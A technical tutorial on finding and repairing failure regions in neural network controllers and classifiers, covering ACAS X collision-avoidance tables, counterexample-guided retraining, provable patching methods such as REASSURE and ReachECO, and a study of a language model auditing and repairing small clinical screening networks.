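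Some regions do no harm because the closed-loop system never enters them. To establish this, the developer computes an over-approximation of all the states that the system can reach from its permitted starting states. If this set does not touch the failure region, the exposure is zero. The result depends on the starting states, the model of the vehicle and the current network. After retraining, the developer has to compute the set again, because the new network may steer the vehicle somewhere else. (The losing set, which matters for repair, runs in the opposite direction, back from the accident.)

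The Pentium division bug came from a wrong claim of this kind. The chip's designers left table entries at 0 where they believed no division would look them up. *Intel's $475 million error* reports that an examination of the chip under a microscope found 16 entries that should have held 2. Eleven had no effect, but divisions could reach the other five. Pratt points out that someone who believes an entry is unreachable won't write a test for it, and he warns that hand-checked proofs create false confidence.

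Intel eventually put a 2 in all the unused entries, so it no longer had to rely on the claim that no input would reach them. The change also made the circuit about a third smaller. When a safe output is this easy to add, adding one to a supposedly unreachable region is better than relying on an argument that no input will get there.

### Four causes and their remedies

A high rating tells the developer that a region needs attention. The right response depends on why the region is on the map.

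| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Network error | The training data or table has a safe output where the network's output is unsafe | Retrain, patch or restrict the network |
| Wrong property | The output breaks the property, but the system behaves as intended | Correct the property and run the verifier again |
| Error in the data or table | The network faithfully reproduces an unsafe output | Correct the source, then retrain |
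| Loose approximation | Only a conservative bound or condition marks the region as unsafe | Tighten the bound or condition and recompute the region |

To find the cause of a failure, the developer can run the network on inputs from the region and compare its outputs with those of the source it learned from. If the source gives the safe answer, the network is at fault. If both give the same answer and it violates the requirement, either the source or the requirement is wrong, and someone who knows the system has to decide which.

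When a network imitates a table that experts designed, flaws in the table are easy to overlook. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) directly checked such a table, from the version of ACAS X that tells pilots of crewed aircraft to climb or descend. This table is similar in design to the one that the ACAS Xu networks imitate, but it is not the same table.

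The team defined a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For each advisory, they worked out every path a pilot obeying it might fly. An intruder that never comes too close to any of these paths is in a safe region for that advisory. They proved this with a theorem prover, assuming that neither aircraft turns, that the intruder keeps a constant speed and that the pilot responds within a set delay. The proof gave them a formula for testing an advisory with simple arithmetic, without simulating the rest of the flight.

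They applied the formula to all 648,591,384,375 points in the table. Assuming a three-second pilot delay, the table's advisory failed at 2.3% of the points, about 15 billion, where another available advisory would have passed. The other 97.7% are not all safe, because they include points where no advisory passes. The 2.3% does not measure exposure, because the designers spaced the points more closely where danger is greater.

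In one of these cases, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute while an intruder 1,200 feet above it is descending at the same rate. If both continue, they pass safely. The table's advisory is "do not climb", and a pilot who obeys it levels off into the intruder's path, causing a near collision about 20 seconds later. A major cause was an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing in the table. Jeannin and colleagues reported such cases to the developers, who began to improve the timing component.

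A network trained on this table would learn the unsafe advisory, and more accurate training would only reproduce it more reliably. Patching the network would leave the error in the table, where the next network would learn it, so it is better to correct the table before retraining. Jeannin and colleagues suggest that designers give a prohibitive score to advisories outside the proved-safe regions when they optimise the table.

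Many of the 15 billion cases instead arose because the original property required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. ACAS X holds back strong advisories until they are needed, to avoid alarming pilots unnecessarily. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) report in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories in the Next-Generation Airborne* that when they turned many of the cases into test encounters, the full system often resolved the conflict with a later advisory. They therefore proved a new condition that allows for one follow-up advisory, which left between 32 million and 899 million cases, depending on the assumed pilot delay and acceleration.

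That change was legitimate because it matched how the system is meant to work, and the team proved the new condition before applying it. If developers weakened a property just because the network fails it, they would hide real failures. They should be able to justify the new requirement without referring to the network's results.

Even the improved condition is stricter than necessary, so an advisory that fails it may still be safe. In an example from the 2016 study, two aircraft are exactly at the 500-foot horizontal limit and moving apart, with the intruder well above the other aircraft. The original condition rejects a climb advisory here, although only infinite upward acceleration could bring them too close. The requirement to avoid a near collision is correct, but the formula used in its place is too conservative.

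Verifiers create similar artefacts when their bounds on a network's possible outputs are too loose. The verifier may be able to prove such a region safe by splitting it further, but until it does, the region counts as undecided.

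## Retraining on the reported regions

When the fault is in the network itself, or the developer has corrected its training data, the most familiar remedy is to train the network further. Retraining adds nothing to the system at run time and uses the same tools that produced the network. But it can change every weight, so the network may improve in the failure regions and get worse elsewhere.

### The counterexample-guided loop

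Most methods repeat the same four steps:

1. Run the verifier, and stop if it proves the property.
2. Otherwise, collect failing inputs.
3. Give each failing input a corrected output, or add a penalty for unsafe outputs to the training loss.
4. Train the network and return to step 1.

Retraining on corrected outputs requires a source of right answers, such as the score table behind ACAS Xu, whereas a penalty can be computed from the property alone. Let f be a function of the output that is at least 0 exactly when the output is safe. A simple penalty for a failing input x is max(0, −f(N(x))), which grows with the size of the violation and is zero once the output is safe.

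Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, state the goal of the loop as an optimisation problem. The new weights θ should

minimise J(θ) subject to f(N_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in the domain,

where J measures how badly the network does its job, for example its training loss. This problem has one constraint for each input, so infinitely many. The loop keeps only the constraints for the counterexamples found so far and adds more in each round. The guarantee therefore comes entirely from the last run of the verifier. Correcting a thousand inputs in a region proves nothing about the inputs between them.

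### Training on whole regions

With a map, the developer can choose training inputs that represent each failure region. In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) compute the exact set of inputs on which a ReLU network fails, as a collection of polytopes, and use the vertices of every polytope as training inputs. Because the network is linear on each polytope, the outputs at the vertices enclose all the unsafe outputs from that polytope.

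Each vertex then needs a safe target output. Yang and colleagues choose the nearest one, just past the boundary of the safe region. For example, property 2 of ACAS Xu requires that "clear of conflict" not have the worst (highest) score. Suppose it scores 5, a strong right turn scores 4, and the other three advisories score less. The nearest boundary point gives both advisories 4.5, and a tiny further step makes the right turn the worst. This output satisfies the property, but the drone follows the advisory with the *best* score, which the correction doesn't change. The nearest safe output meets the formal requirement with the least change, but an expert might choose a different one. If the developer has a trustworthy source of answers, its labels are preferable.

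In the 2021 version, the corrected vertices join the ordinary training data. In the later published version, Yang and colleagues put the distance to safety directly into the loss:

L_unsafe(θ) = Σ (distance from N_θ(v) to the nearest safe output),

where the sum runs over the vertices v of all failure regions and all properties. This version needs no training data. A second version, which they call minimal repair, also tries to preserve the network's other behaviour by minimising

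a · L_unsafe(θ) + (1 − a) · L_data(θ),

where L_data is the error on the training data and a sets the balance between the two aims. After each round of training, the tool recomputes the regions, because new weights move them. Even if every old vertex is now safe, the inputs between them may not be. At one vertex the right turn may score worse than "clear of conflict", and at another the left turn may. Halfway between them, "clear of conflict" can still be the worst of all.

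Yang and colleagues tested both versions on the 35 ACAS Xu networks that violated at least one property, and compared the results with ART, an earlier method that trains against an over-approximation of the network's possible outputs. They had no access to the original training data, so they sampled inputs evenly from the domain and used the original network's answers as labels. "Agreement" below is the share of 5,000 test inputs on which the repaired network gives the same answer as the original.

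| Method | Networks repaired | Lowest agreement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 33 of 35 | 88.74% | 94.87% |
| ART with refinement | 35 of 35 | 90.38% | 96.23% |
| Distance loss only | 35 of 35 | 98.66% | 99.74% |
| Distance loss plus training data | 35 of 35 | 99.38% | 99.83% |

The gap between the last two rows is about five test inputs per network, and the last row shows the best of six settings for each network. The gap to ART is much larger. On one network, ART also changed the outputs covered by properties 3 and 4, which the original network already satisfied. Yang and colleagues attribute this to ART's over-approximation, so an imprecise map of the failure regions can lead to retraining where nothing was wrong.

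The high agreement is limited evidence because evenly spread test inputs rarely fall near a small failure region, where side effects are most likely, and don't reflect real air traffic. Most of the violations probably concern property 2. If that property was stricter than necessary, much of this retraining changed behaviour that was already acceptable.

Repair with exact regions can also be slow. For 33 of the networks, it took 65.5 seconds on average, slightly less than with ART. The other two networks had properties covering large parts of the input space, and their repairs took about one hour and two hours, compared with just over a minute with ART.

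The second experiment used a simulated rocket landing on a barge. The controller had nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons, and it was trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Two properties required it to counter a tilt of 6 to 20 degrees with its main engine or side thrusters. The task has no table of correct actions, so Yang and colleagues started practice landings from the vertices of the failure regions and gave each unsafe action the lowest reward the controller had previously received.

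All 15 attempts to repair three controllers, five for each, ended in a proof after two to six rounds, which took 5 to 44 minutes. The average reward rose in 11 attempts and fell in four. For one controller, the results ranged from 8.5% better to 16.5% worse, although the attempts differed only in the randomness of training. A developer who has the time should retrain several times and choose among the networks that pass verification.

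Yang and colleagues released their code as Veritex. Later researchers also trained on regions but looked for ways to find them with less computation.

### Whether the loop ends

The loop may not finish, because each round removes the known counterexamples but the new weights may create others. Boetius and colleagues worked out when the loop must end, assuming that each round corrects all the counterexamples found so far. A "worst" counterexample is one with the lowest possible value of f.

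| Model | Inputs the property covers | Verifier returns | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model or single ReLU neuron | Bounded | Worst counterexample | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Worst counterexample | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Worst counterexample | No |
| Any model, even a linear one | Bounded or unbounded | Any counterexample | No |

In the proof for linear models, f is linear in the input and the domain is a polytope, so a worst counterexample can always be found at a vertex. A polytope has finitely many vertices, and a vertex can't be a counterexample again once the loop has corrected it, so the vertices eventually run out. This argument fails for neural networks because the worst input can lie anywhere in the domain and can move whenever the weights change. Properties in practice have bounded domains, so they fall in the unresolved row.

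The choice of counterexample can determine whether retraining ever finishes. Let the model be N(x) = θ − x for inputs between 0 and 1, and require N(x) ≥ 0. Any θ of at least 1 is safe. Training starts at θ = 0, and each round sets θ to the smallest value that corrects all the counterexamples found so far. Suppose the verifier returns 1/2 − 1/(k + 2) in round k, which gives 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10. Each is a genuine counterexample, and θ rises to match it, but θ never reaches 1/2, so the loop runs forever. If the verifier instead returned the worst counterexample, x = 1, retraining would finish after one correction.

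This result has mattered little in practice, even though most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. Boetius and colleagues ran the loop with both kinds of verifier and never saw it run forever for this reason. In the 34 ACAS Xu repairs described in the slides for their paper, the worst-case verifier needed fewer rounds 79% of the time, but the ordinary one finished sooner in 97% of cases because each of its rounds was much faster.

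If a single linear inequality defines the safe outputs, the worst input in each region of an exact map is one of the region's vertices, which the map already lists. The developer can also use the map to check whether the failing share of the domain shrinks from round to round. If it does, it makes sense to continue. If the share stays the same while the regions move, more rounds of the same training are unlikely to help. There is no proof that the retraining terminates, so the developer should set a limit on the number of rounds in advance. Yang and colleagues set theirs at 100.

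### Replacing single attacks with regions

To save time, many training loops search for counterexamples with a fast attack and call the verifier only when the attack finds nothing. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from an input and repeatedly moves it in the direction that makes the violation worse, so it explores only the area near its starting points. If it misses a distant failure region, the loop calls the slow verifier too early, gets one more counterexample and starts again.

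*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* tests whether mapping the regions avoids these wasted calls. The networks it trains are safety certificates, not controllers. A certificate assigns a number V(x) to each state of a system, and the states with V(x) ≤ 0 are the ones claimed to be safe. For this claim to hold, every claimed state must respect the safety limits, and the system's fixed backup controller must never take the system from a claimed state to an unclaimed one. A failing input is a claimed state that breaks either condition.

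The method finds boxes of failing inputs much as RF-ProVe does. It draws new states from these boxes, checks each one, and trains the certificate on those that fail. Because of this check, a box that includes some valid states only wastes samples. A missed region is worse, since its failures stay in the certificate until the verifier finds them.

The table compares the two approaches on five control tasks, with results averaged over three runs. The last two columns show the share of truly safe states that the finished certificate covers.

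| Task (number of state variables) | Verifier calls, attacks | Verifier calls, regions | Minutes, attacks | Minutes, regions | Coverage, attacks | Coverage, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4 | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% |
| Unicycle (3) | 1.3 | 1.0 | 97 | 21 | 94.3% | 94.6% |
| Model racing car (4) | – | 6.3 | over 150 | 29 | – | 61.6% |
| Cart and pole (4) | 4.7 | 2.0 | 139 | 33 | 45.9% | 45.0% |
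| Robot arm (6) | 9.0 | 7.0 | 133 | 29 | 49.0% | 69.9% |

The saving in time is clearer than the saving in verifier calls. For the robot arm, the number of calls with attacks varied so much between runs that the drop from 9 to 7 could be chance. On the cart-and-pole task, the failing set has curved edges that boxes fit poorly, and the final certificate was no larger than before.

A further test compared training on the reported regions with training on randomly sampled states. For the pendulum, random sampling did almost as well, taking 1,934 rounds on average against 1,563 for the regions. For the robot arm, random sampling produced no valid certificate within 5,000 rounds, while training on the regions took 2,129. The arm has six state variables, so random points seldom land in the failing set, and knowing where that set lies helps much more.

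These results may not carry over fully to controllers. Retraining can often fix a failure in a certificate by reducing the set of states it marks as safe, but that fix isn't available for a controller, which has to output an action in every state.

### What retraining breaks

A *regression* is an input that the old network handled correctly and the new one doesn't. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) counted regressions for 16 repair methods on five image classifiers with 8 to 249 layers. The study sorted the methods by how much of the network each one changes. Those that can change the whole network work by retraining or similar global adjustments.

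| Part of the network changed | Share of wrong answers fixed | Share of all test inputs newly broken |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Selected neurons | 7.32% | 1.72% |
| Selected layers | 5.99% | 0.94% |

The percentages of errors fixed and inputs broken have different bases, which makes the repairs look better than they are. Suppose a classifier gets 13% of its inputs wrong. Fixing 14.82% of those errors corrects 1.93% of all inputs, and breaking 1.94% cancels the gain. A more accurate classifier would lose accuracy at these rates. The measured changes are consistent with this, since the whole-network methods improved accuracy by only 0.17% on average and the other two groups of methods reduced it.

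Methods that fixed more errors also tended to introduce more new ones. In one case, Editable Training fixed 36.49% of the errors but caused new errors on 12.39% of the inputs. Of 63 combinations of method and classifier, only 11 fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, though ten of those 11 used whole-network methods. Results were also worse on larger classifiers. A method that fixed over 70% of the errors in the smallest classifier fixed 2.62% in a much larger one and ruined the largest.

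Developers could try to forbid regressions altogether. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Fujitsu tried this with a classifier for car images. The team searched for better values for a small set of weights instead of retraining the network. Their scoring rule rewarded each misclassified image that the repair corrected and each correctly classified image that stayed correct. They tried 66 settings, with ten runs each.

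The more weight Nakagawa and colleagues gave to keeping correct images correct, the fewer regressions they saw, but the fewer repairs too. When they allowed no regressions on either the training or the test images, about zero or one repair remained, and some settings left the weights almost unchanged. The outcome also depended on the fault. When the repair targeted front and back views of cars, they found a setting without regressions, but overall accuracy improved only slightly. For partly hidden cars, they kept the overall accuracy but not every correct answer. They add that regressions on unknown data are inherently difficult to suppress, because a repair can only work from known data.

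Both studies concern image classifiers, for which a test set is the only practical check. The small controllers in Yang and colleagues' experiments fared much better, and a verifier can check a controller's properties on every input in the domain. But it can't detect a regression that no property describes, such as a drone that turns more often than it needs to. Kresse and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed far more of a controller's behaviour than local patches did. After retraining, the developer therefore has to recheck every property, including those the old network met, and compare the two networks on logged inputs. Any input outside the failure regions on which they disagree is worth examining.

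### When retraining is the right choice

Retraining suits faults that affect the network broadly. You et al. recommend whole-network methods when the training data lacks some kind of input or when the network failed to learn a pattern during training. A developer can test for missing data by counting the training inputs in each failure region. If a region contains almost none, the network's outputs there have little basis in the training data, and adding new data with correct labels addresses the cause. An edit confined to the region would not make up for missing data outside it.

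A large number of regions can also favour retraining, especially if they have something in common. Suppose a map lists 400 small boxes and nearly all involve high closing speeds. They probably have one cause, such as a badly scaled speed input or too few fast encounters in the training data. Correcting that cause and retraining may remove most of the boxes at once, while 400 separate edits would each need checking. Retraining is also the natural response when the developer has corrected the table or data that the network imitates.

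Retraining is harder to justify for a good network with a few small failure regions, because there is little to gain and a lot of correct behaviour to lose. There may also be no time to retrain, for example when a new obstacle appears in the path of a robot already in service. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this situation on four control tasks with five new obstacles. Retraining the controller and its certificate from scratch failed in most cases. Their method first adjusts the certificate near the obstacle, then the controller there as well, and retrains only as a last resort, within the affected region. It succeeded every time and was 17.3 times faster on average in the cases where both worked, although the controller's reward fell by 16.2%. Continuing from the old weights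 would be faster than starting from scratch, so the comparison probably overstates how long ordinary retraining takes.

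## Patching the network inside the regions

To patch a network, the developer lists the failure regions and the outputs allowed there, and an algorithm computes an edit that provably makes the network produce an allowed output for every input in those regions. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the domain, so the choice between methods depends largely on how they change the network's outputs there.

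### Changing one layer

Finding new weights directly is hard because each weight in a ReLU network affects both the linear formula on each region of the input space and the boundaries between regions, where the ReLUs switch. Finding a repair is NP-hard even when only one layer may change.

In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) make two copies of the network. The activation channel keeps the original weights and only determines which ReLUs are on. The value channel computes the output using those on/off states, whatever the signs of its own ReLU inputs. Before any edit, the pair gives the same outputs as the original network. If the developer then changes one layer of the value channel, the boundaries between the linear regions stay where they were, and the output for any fixed input depends linearly on the changes to the weights.

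A linear program can therefore find the repair. It minimises the total or the largest change to the weights, subject to one set of linear inequalities for each listed input. To repair a whole failure region, developers only need to list the vertices of its linear pieces, provided the set of safe outputs is convex. This repair can't move the pieces, although retraining can, so safe outputs at the vertices guarantee safe outputs throughout each piece.

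In one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's examples, a network with a single input x outputs −x between 0 and 1, and −1 between 1 and 2. The repaired network must output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The original network is linear on two pieces of that interval, with vertices at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, where it outputs −0.5, −1 and −1. The smallest first-layer change that meets the requirement lowers one weight by 0.2, which changes the outputs at the vertices to −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7.

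The edit also changes the network's output for unlisted inputs. At x = 2, the output rises from −1 to −0.6, a larger change than anywhere in the repaired interval. The linear program keeps the change in the weights small, but this does not guarantee a small change in behaviour.

Two of the repaired outputs also lie exactly on the permitted limits, as is typical of minimal repairs, so rounding the weights could push them outside. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that repair tools search over continuous weights and then round them. A repair therefore needs a safety margin, just as a proof does, and the developer should verify the rounded network.

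If the linear program has no solution, no change to that layer of the value channel can satisfy the requirement. This happened on an ACAS Xu network that violates property 8, where only the last layer could be repaired. The method needs all the linear pieces of a region, and for a network of this size Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute them only in one or two dimensions. They therefore repaired ten two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional domain, which took 21 seconds. They then tested the repaired network on 5,466 other counterexamples and on 5,466 inputs that the original network had handled correctly.

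| | Other counterexamples corrected | Correct inputs broken |
|---|---|---|
| Provable repair | 5,176 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 5,250 | 650 |

Fine-tuning left 181 of the points it trained on wrong, up from 3 before it started. The provable repair did better, but its proof applies only to flat slices. These have no volume in five dimensions, so the proof covers almost none of the domain, and 290 of the other counterexamples still failed.

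Property 8 raised a second difficulty because it permits either of two advisories, and a linear program can't express "or". At each vertex, Sotoudeh and Thakur required whichever of the two the original network had scored higher. Property 2 has the same form, since "clear of conflict" must score better than at least one of the other four advisories. For such a property, someone has to choose among the safe answers before the repair can start.

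### Keeping the original architecture

The two-channel network has twice as many parameters as the original, and its output can jump at the boundaries between linear regions. Verifiers and other software written for ordinary networks may not accept it. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that changes only the parameters of an ordinary network, not its structure.

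The tool APRNN can change the weights of one layer and the constants of that layer and all later ones. For each listed input, it adds inequalities that keep every affected ReLU in a chosen state, on or off. With the states fixed, the output is linear in the weights and constants being changed, so a linear program can find the repair. The added inequalities guarantee the property but are stricter than it requires, so the program may find no solution even though a repair exists.

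The same approach covers a whole polytope if each ReLU is in the same state at all the polytope's vertices, because the network is then linear on the polytope. The developer has to supply the vertices. A five-dimensional box has only 32, but a box around a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴, which is too many to supply. The method scales much further for single inputs, and Tao and colleagues repaired image classifiers as large as ResNet152. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, extends provable repair to another common type of image classifier, with a guarantee for a finite set of images.

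An edit that preserves the architecture can also change outputs far from the listed inputs. In an example from Tao and colleagues, a one-input network outputs 0.25 at −1.5 and −0.25 at −0.5, and both outputs must lie within 0.1 of zero. The repair changes one weight from −1 to −0.4 and the final constant from −0.5 to −0.2. The new constant raises the output by 0.3 for every positive input, although both listed inputs are negative.

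A developer can limit such side effects by adding constraints that keep the network correct in regions where it already works. Each added region makes the linear program larger and may leave it without a solution.

### A patch confined to the region

The alternative is to leave the existing weights alone and add a small network whose output is zero almost everywhere outside the failure region. Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1 and its output must be at least 0. The output is negative only between 0.4 and 0.5, where it dips to −0.2. Let

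g(x) = [ReLU(x − 0.39) − ReLU(x − 0.40) − ReLU(x − 0.50) + ReLU(x − 0.51)] / 0.01.

This function is 0 up to 0.39, rises linearly to 1 at 0.40, stays at 1 until 0.50, and falls back to 0 at 0.51. At x = 0.45, it equals (0.06 − 0.05)/0.01 = 1, and at x = 0.6, it equals (0.21 − 0.20 − 0.10 + 0.09)/0.01 = 0.

Adding 0.2 · g(x) to the output takes four extra neurons and raises the lowest point of the dip from −0.2 to 0. Outside the failure region, the patch alters only the strips from 0.39 to 0.40 and from 0.50 to 0.51, which make up 2% of the domain. In each strip the added output changes by 0.2 over a distance of 0.01, so the patch adds a slope of 20, and narrower strips would need steeper slopes.

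| Width of each strip | Share of domain altered outside the region | Added slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 20 |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 200 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02% | 2,000 |

A steep slope makes the output sensitive to small errors in the input. A sensor error of 0.001 can switch the whole correction on or off if the strips are 0.001 wide. Strips also take up relatively more space in higher dimensions. A border 0.01 wide around a five-dimensional box with sides of 0.1 has a larger volume than the box.

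REASSURE, the tool that Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, present, builds patches of this kind for networks with any number of inputs. It makes one for each linear piece on which the network fails. A linear program finds the smallest linear correction p(x) that makes the output safe on the piece. A *support network* g(x) equals 1 on the piece and falls to 0 just outside it. The tool then adds

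h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K),

where K is at least as large as p ever gets in either direction. Where g is 1, h equals p, and where g is 0, h is 0. With p = K = 0.2, this formula gives exactly the one-input patch above.

Two patches that share a border would both correct the output there. REASSURE avoids this by applying the first correction to both pieces and then adding the difference between the two corrections only on the second piece.

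Fu and Li prove that if the edges are steep enough, the patch leaves every linear piece that doesn't touch the repaired one unchanged, and no neighbouring piece that met the property starts to violate it. They give no formula for how steep the edges must be, so the developer still has to run the verifier on the patched network. The guarantee also covers only the property under repair. In the one-input example, the output at x = 0.40 rises from 0 to 0.2, so the patched network would now violate a second property that capped the output at 0.15.

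Fu and Li compared their patches with the two-channel method on a simplified, three-input version of ACAS Xu. The network should advise a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, but it failed to do so on 87 linear pieces. They measured side effects with the mirror-image property for an intruder approaching from the right, which the original network satisfied on 79 pieces. Each cell in the table gives the share of these 79 pieces on which the repair broke the property, followed by the accuracy on the training data, which was 97.9% before the repair.

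| Pieces repaired | REASSURE | Two-channel, first hidden layer | Two-channel, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0%, 98.1% | 4%, 89.6% | 16%, 71.4% |
| 50 | 0%, 98.1% | 8%, 83.8% | 66%, 70.5% |
| 87 | 0%, 97.8% | 0%, 85.6% | 66%, 70.5% |

The two-channel repairs corrected every listed piece, as their proof guarantees, but made advisories elsewhere worse. In the last column, the repair for intruders from the left introduced errors into two thirds of the pieces that had been correct for intruders from the right.

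Each local patch added about 66 parameters to a network of roughly 3,000, so all 87 together added about 5,700. The two-channel method adds 3,000 however many pieces it repairs, so it adds fewer parameters than local patches when there are more than about 45 pieces to repair.

A local patch also corrects only failures inside the mapped regions, whereas changing a whole layer may correct similar failures nearby, as it did on the ACAS Xu slices. Tao and colleagues found that APRNN's repairs carried over to similar inputs better than REASSURE's. The choice between the two kinds of repair therefore depends partly on how complete the map is.

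| Method | What can change outside the listed regions | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Two-channel repair | Any output | Low-dimensional regions, or finding out whether changing one layer can work at all |
| Architecture-preserving repair | Any output | Large networks, or software that accepts only the original structure |
| Local patches | Outputs in the border strips | A complete map with few failing pieces |

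### Controllers whose mistake comes earlier

These methods assume that the developer knows which outputs are safe in each region. For a controller, that can be the hardest part. Suppose a car is closing on the vehicle ahead at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to match the other vehicle's speed, so at a gap of 30 metres no action can prevent a collision. The state belongs to the *losing set*, the states from which the controller can no longer avoid an unsafe state. A patch there is useless, because the faulty action came several steps earlier, when the car could still have braked in time.

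If the developer knows the losing set, repair becomes a one-step problem, since each action only has to keep the system out of that set. But computing the set exactly can be intractable, and for sufficiently general systems no algorithm can do it. ReachECO, the tool by Kresse and colleagues (November 2026), instead works backwards from failed proofs:

1. Starting from the permitted initial states, it computes boxes that contain every state the system could reach at the next step.
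2. If an action could lead to an unsafe state or into the known part of the losing set, the tool searches for a different action.
3. If no action works, it goes back one step and searches there for an action that keeps the system safe for one step longer. It repeats this until it finds one or reaches the initial states.
4. It changes the controller and resumes the forward computation from the earliest step that the change affects.

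At first, the known part of the losing set may contain only the unsafe states. When every available action from a box leads into the set, the tool adds that box, so later searches can stop sooner. On a small version of a cruise-control task, learning the losing set cut the average time from 163 to 29 seconds. The task took 3 seconds when the exact set was supplied in advance.

Repairs for different failures can conflict. One may require the controller to brake in a situation where another requires it to coast. ReachECO therefore stores all the safe continuations it has found for each failure, not just the first. A constraint solver then looks for one controller that satisfies every repair while staying close to the original. If there is none, the tool goes further back in time for some of the conflicting repairs.

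The method depends on an unusual kind of controller that divides the state space into a finite number of cells and assigns one action to each. A digital circuit computes that action exactly. A patch adds a stored correction whenever the state falls in a repaired cell. The controller's output already jumps from cell to cell, so the patch needs no border strips and leaves all other cells unchanged.

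Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the tool returns is safe for the number of steps checked, or for unlimited time if the set of reachable states stops growing. The procedure always ends, but it may end with "unknown". If it tries every available action and the solver doesn't time out, it finds a repair whenever one can be proved safe using its approximate model of the motion. The repair may not be the smallest, because the search for a smaller one stops after 60 seconds.

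### What the controller repairs changed

In the main experiment, a car had to avoid hitting a vehicle moving ahead of it at constant speed. The initial states covered about 96% of those from which the car could still avoid a collision. The methods in the first four rows of the table received the exact losing set, while those in the last two received only the set of states that count as a collision.

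| Method | Proved safe | Time | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning, cell-based controller | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| Fine-tuning, ReLU controller | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| REASSURE, ReLU controller | Could not be checked | 88 s | 1.2% |
| ReachECO, collision states only | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| STLGym (fine-tuning), collision states only | No | 47 s | 41.4% |

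The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because they concern the same type of controller. Fine-tuning changed nearly all of the controller's behaviour to obtain the proof, while ReachECO changed only about a twelfth of it. ReachECO's changes lay mostly along the edge of the losing set, even when the tool had to find that edge. The repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

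The comparison with the ReLU controllers is weaker. Fine-tuning changed 47.8% of the behaviour there, but the average size of the changes was 0.036, the same as for ReachECO, so many of them were probably tiny. REASSURE changed the least behaviour, partly because its one test network was safer to begin with. The verifier NCubeV did not support the structure of the patched network, so nobody could prove that the local patches had made the car safe. Before choosing a patching method, a developer should check that the verifier supports the kind of network the method produces.

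Docking2D, a simulated spacecraft docking task, needed a much longer proof, with more than 850 steps before every possible path had reached the goal. ReachECO certified all three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes. One needed no change. Another had passed all 1,000 simulated runs but needed new actions in five cells. The third was safe in only 75.9% of runs from the initial region, and the tool repaired it by changing 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total.

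Correcting those few cells still required about 6,400 additional lookup tables, the basic elements of the circuit. A simpler patch would correct every cell from which the controller might enter the unsafe set, whether or not the system can reach that cell. Kresse and colleagues estimate that this would require at least 120,000 lookup tables.

In Car2D, a car had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller was safe in 1,000 simulated runs, yet the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and obtained a proof of safety. The simulated runs rarely visited some of these cells. The repairs there may have removed rare failures that the simulations missed, or they may have changed correct actions that only looked unsafe because the verifier's boxes were too large. A developer who can't tell which happened may still accept such a patch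 if it reduces performance only slightly.

All three systems have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the main open challenge.

When a patch changes how a system moves, developers also need to check the border of the patched area. The certificate repair method by Lv and colleagues encloses a new obstacle in a box with a margin around it and uses a separate safety certificate inside. Two valid certificates don't by themselves prove that the whole system is safe, because a state that is safe under one may be unsafe under the other. The method therefore computes where the system can enter and leave the box, and checks that the guarantee still holds at each crossing.

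### Edits written by a language model

A language model can also edit weights directly, without a linear program or a proof. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tested this on small networks that screen requests for radiotherapy plans. Each network follows four written rules to decide whether a request can go to automated planning or needs a physicist's review. Nusrat and Nusrat planted flaws through the training data, for example by hiding one of the rules or shifting a dose threshold. They then gave Claude Opus 5.5 the rules and the raw weights, but no data and no way to run code.

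The model identified the flaw in 16 of 18 networks and repaired all 16. It changed a median of 3 of the 433 parameters, and at most 53. On about 420,000 test requests, 14 of the repairs made no correct decisions wrong, and the other two made 2 and 18 wrong. Fine-tuning with the original training schedule repaired all 18 networks, but it changed nearly every parameter and made between 0 and 114 correct decisions wrong. It had the advantage of 200,000 correctly labelled requests, including the kind each network got wrong.

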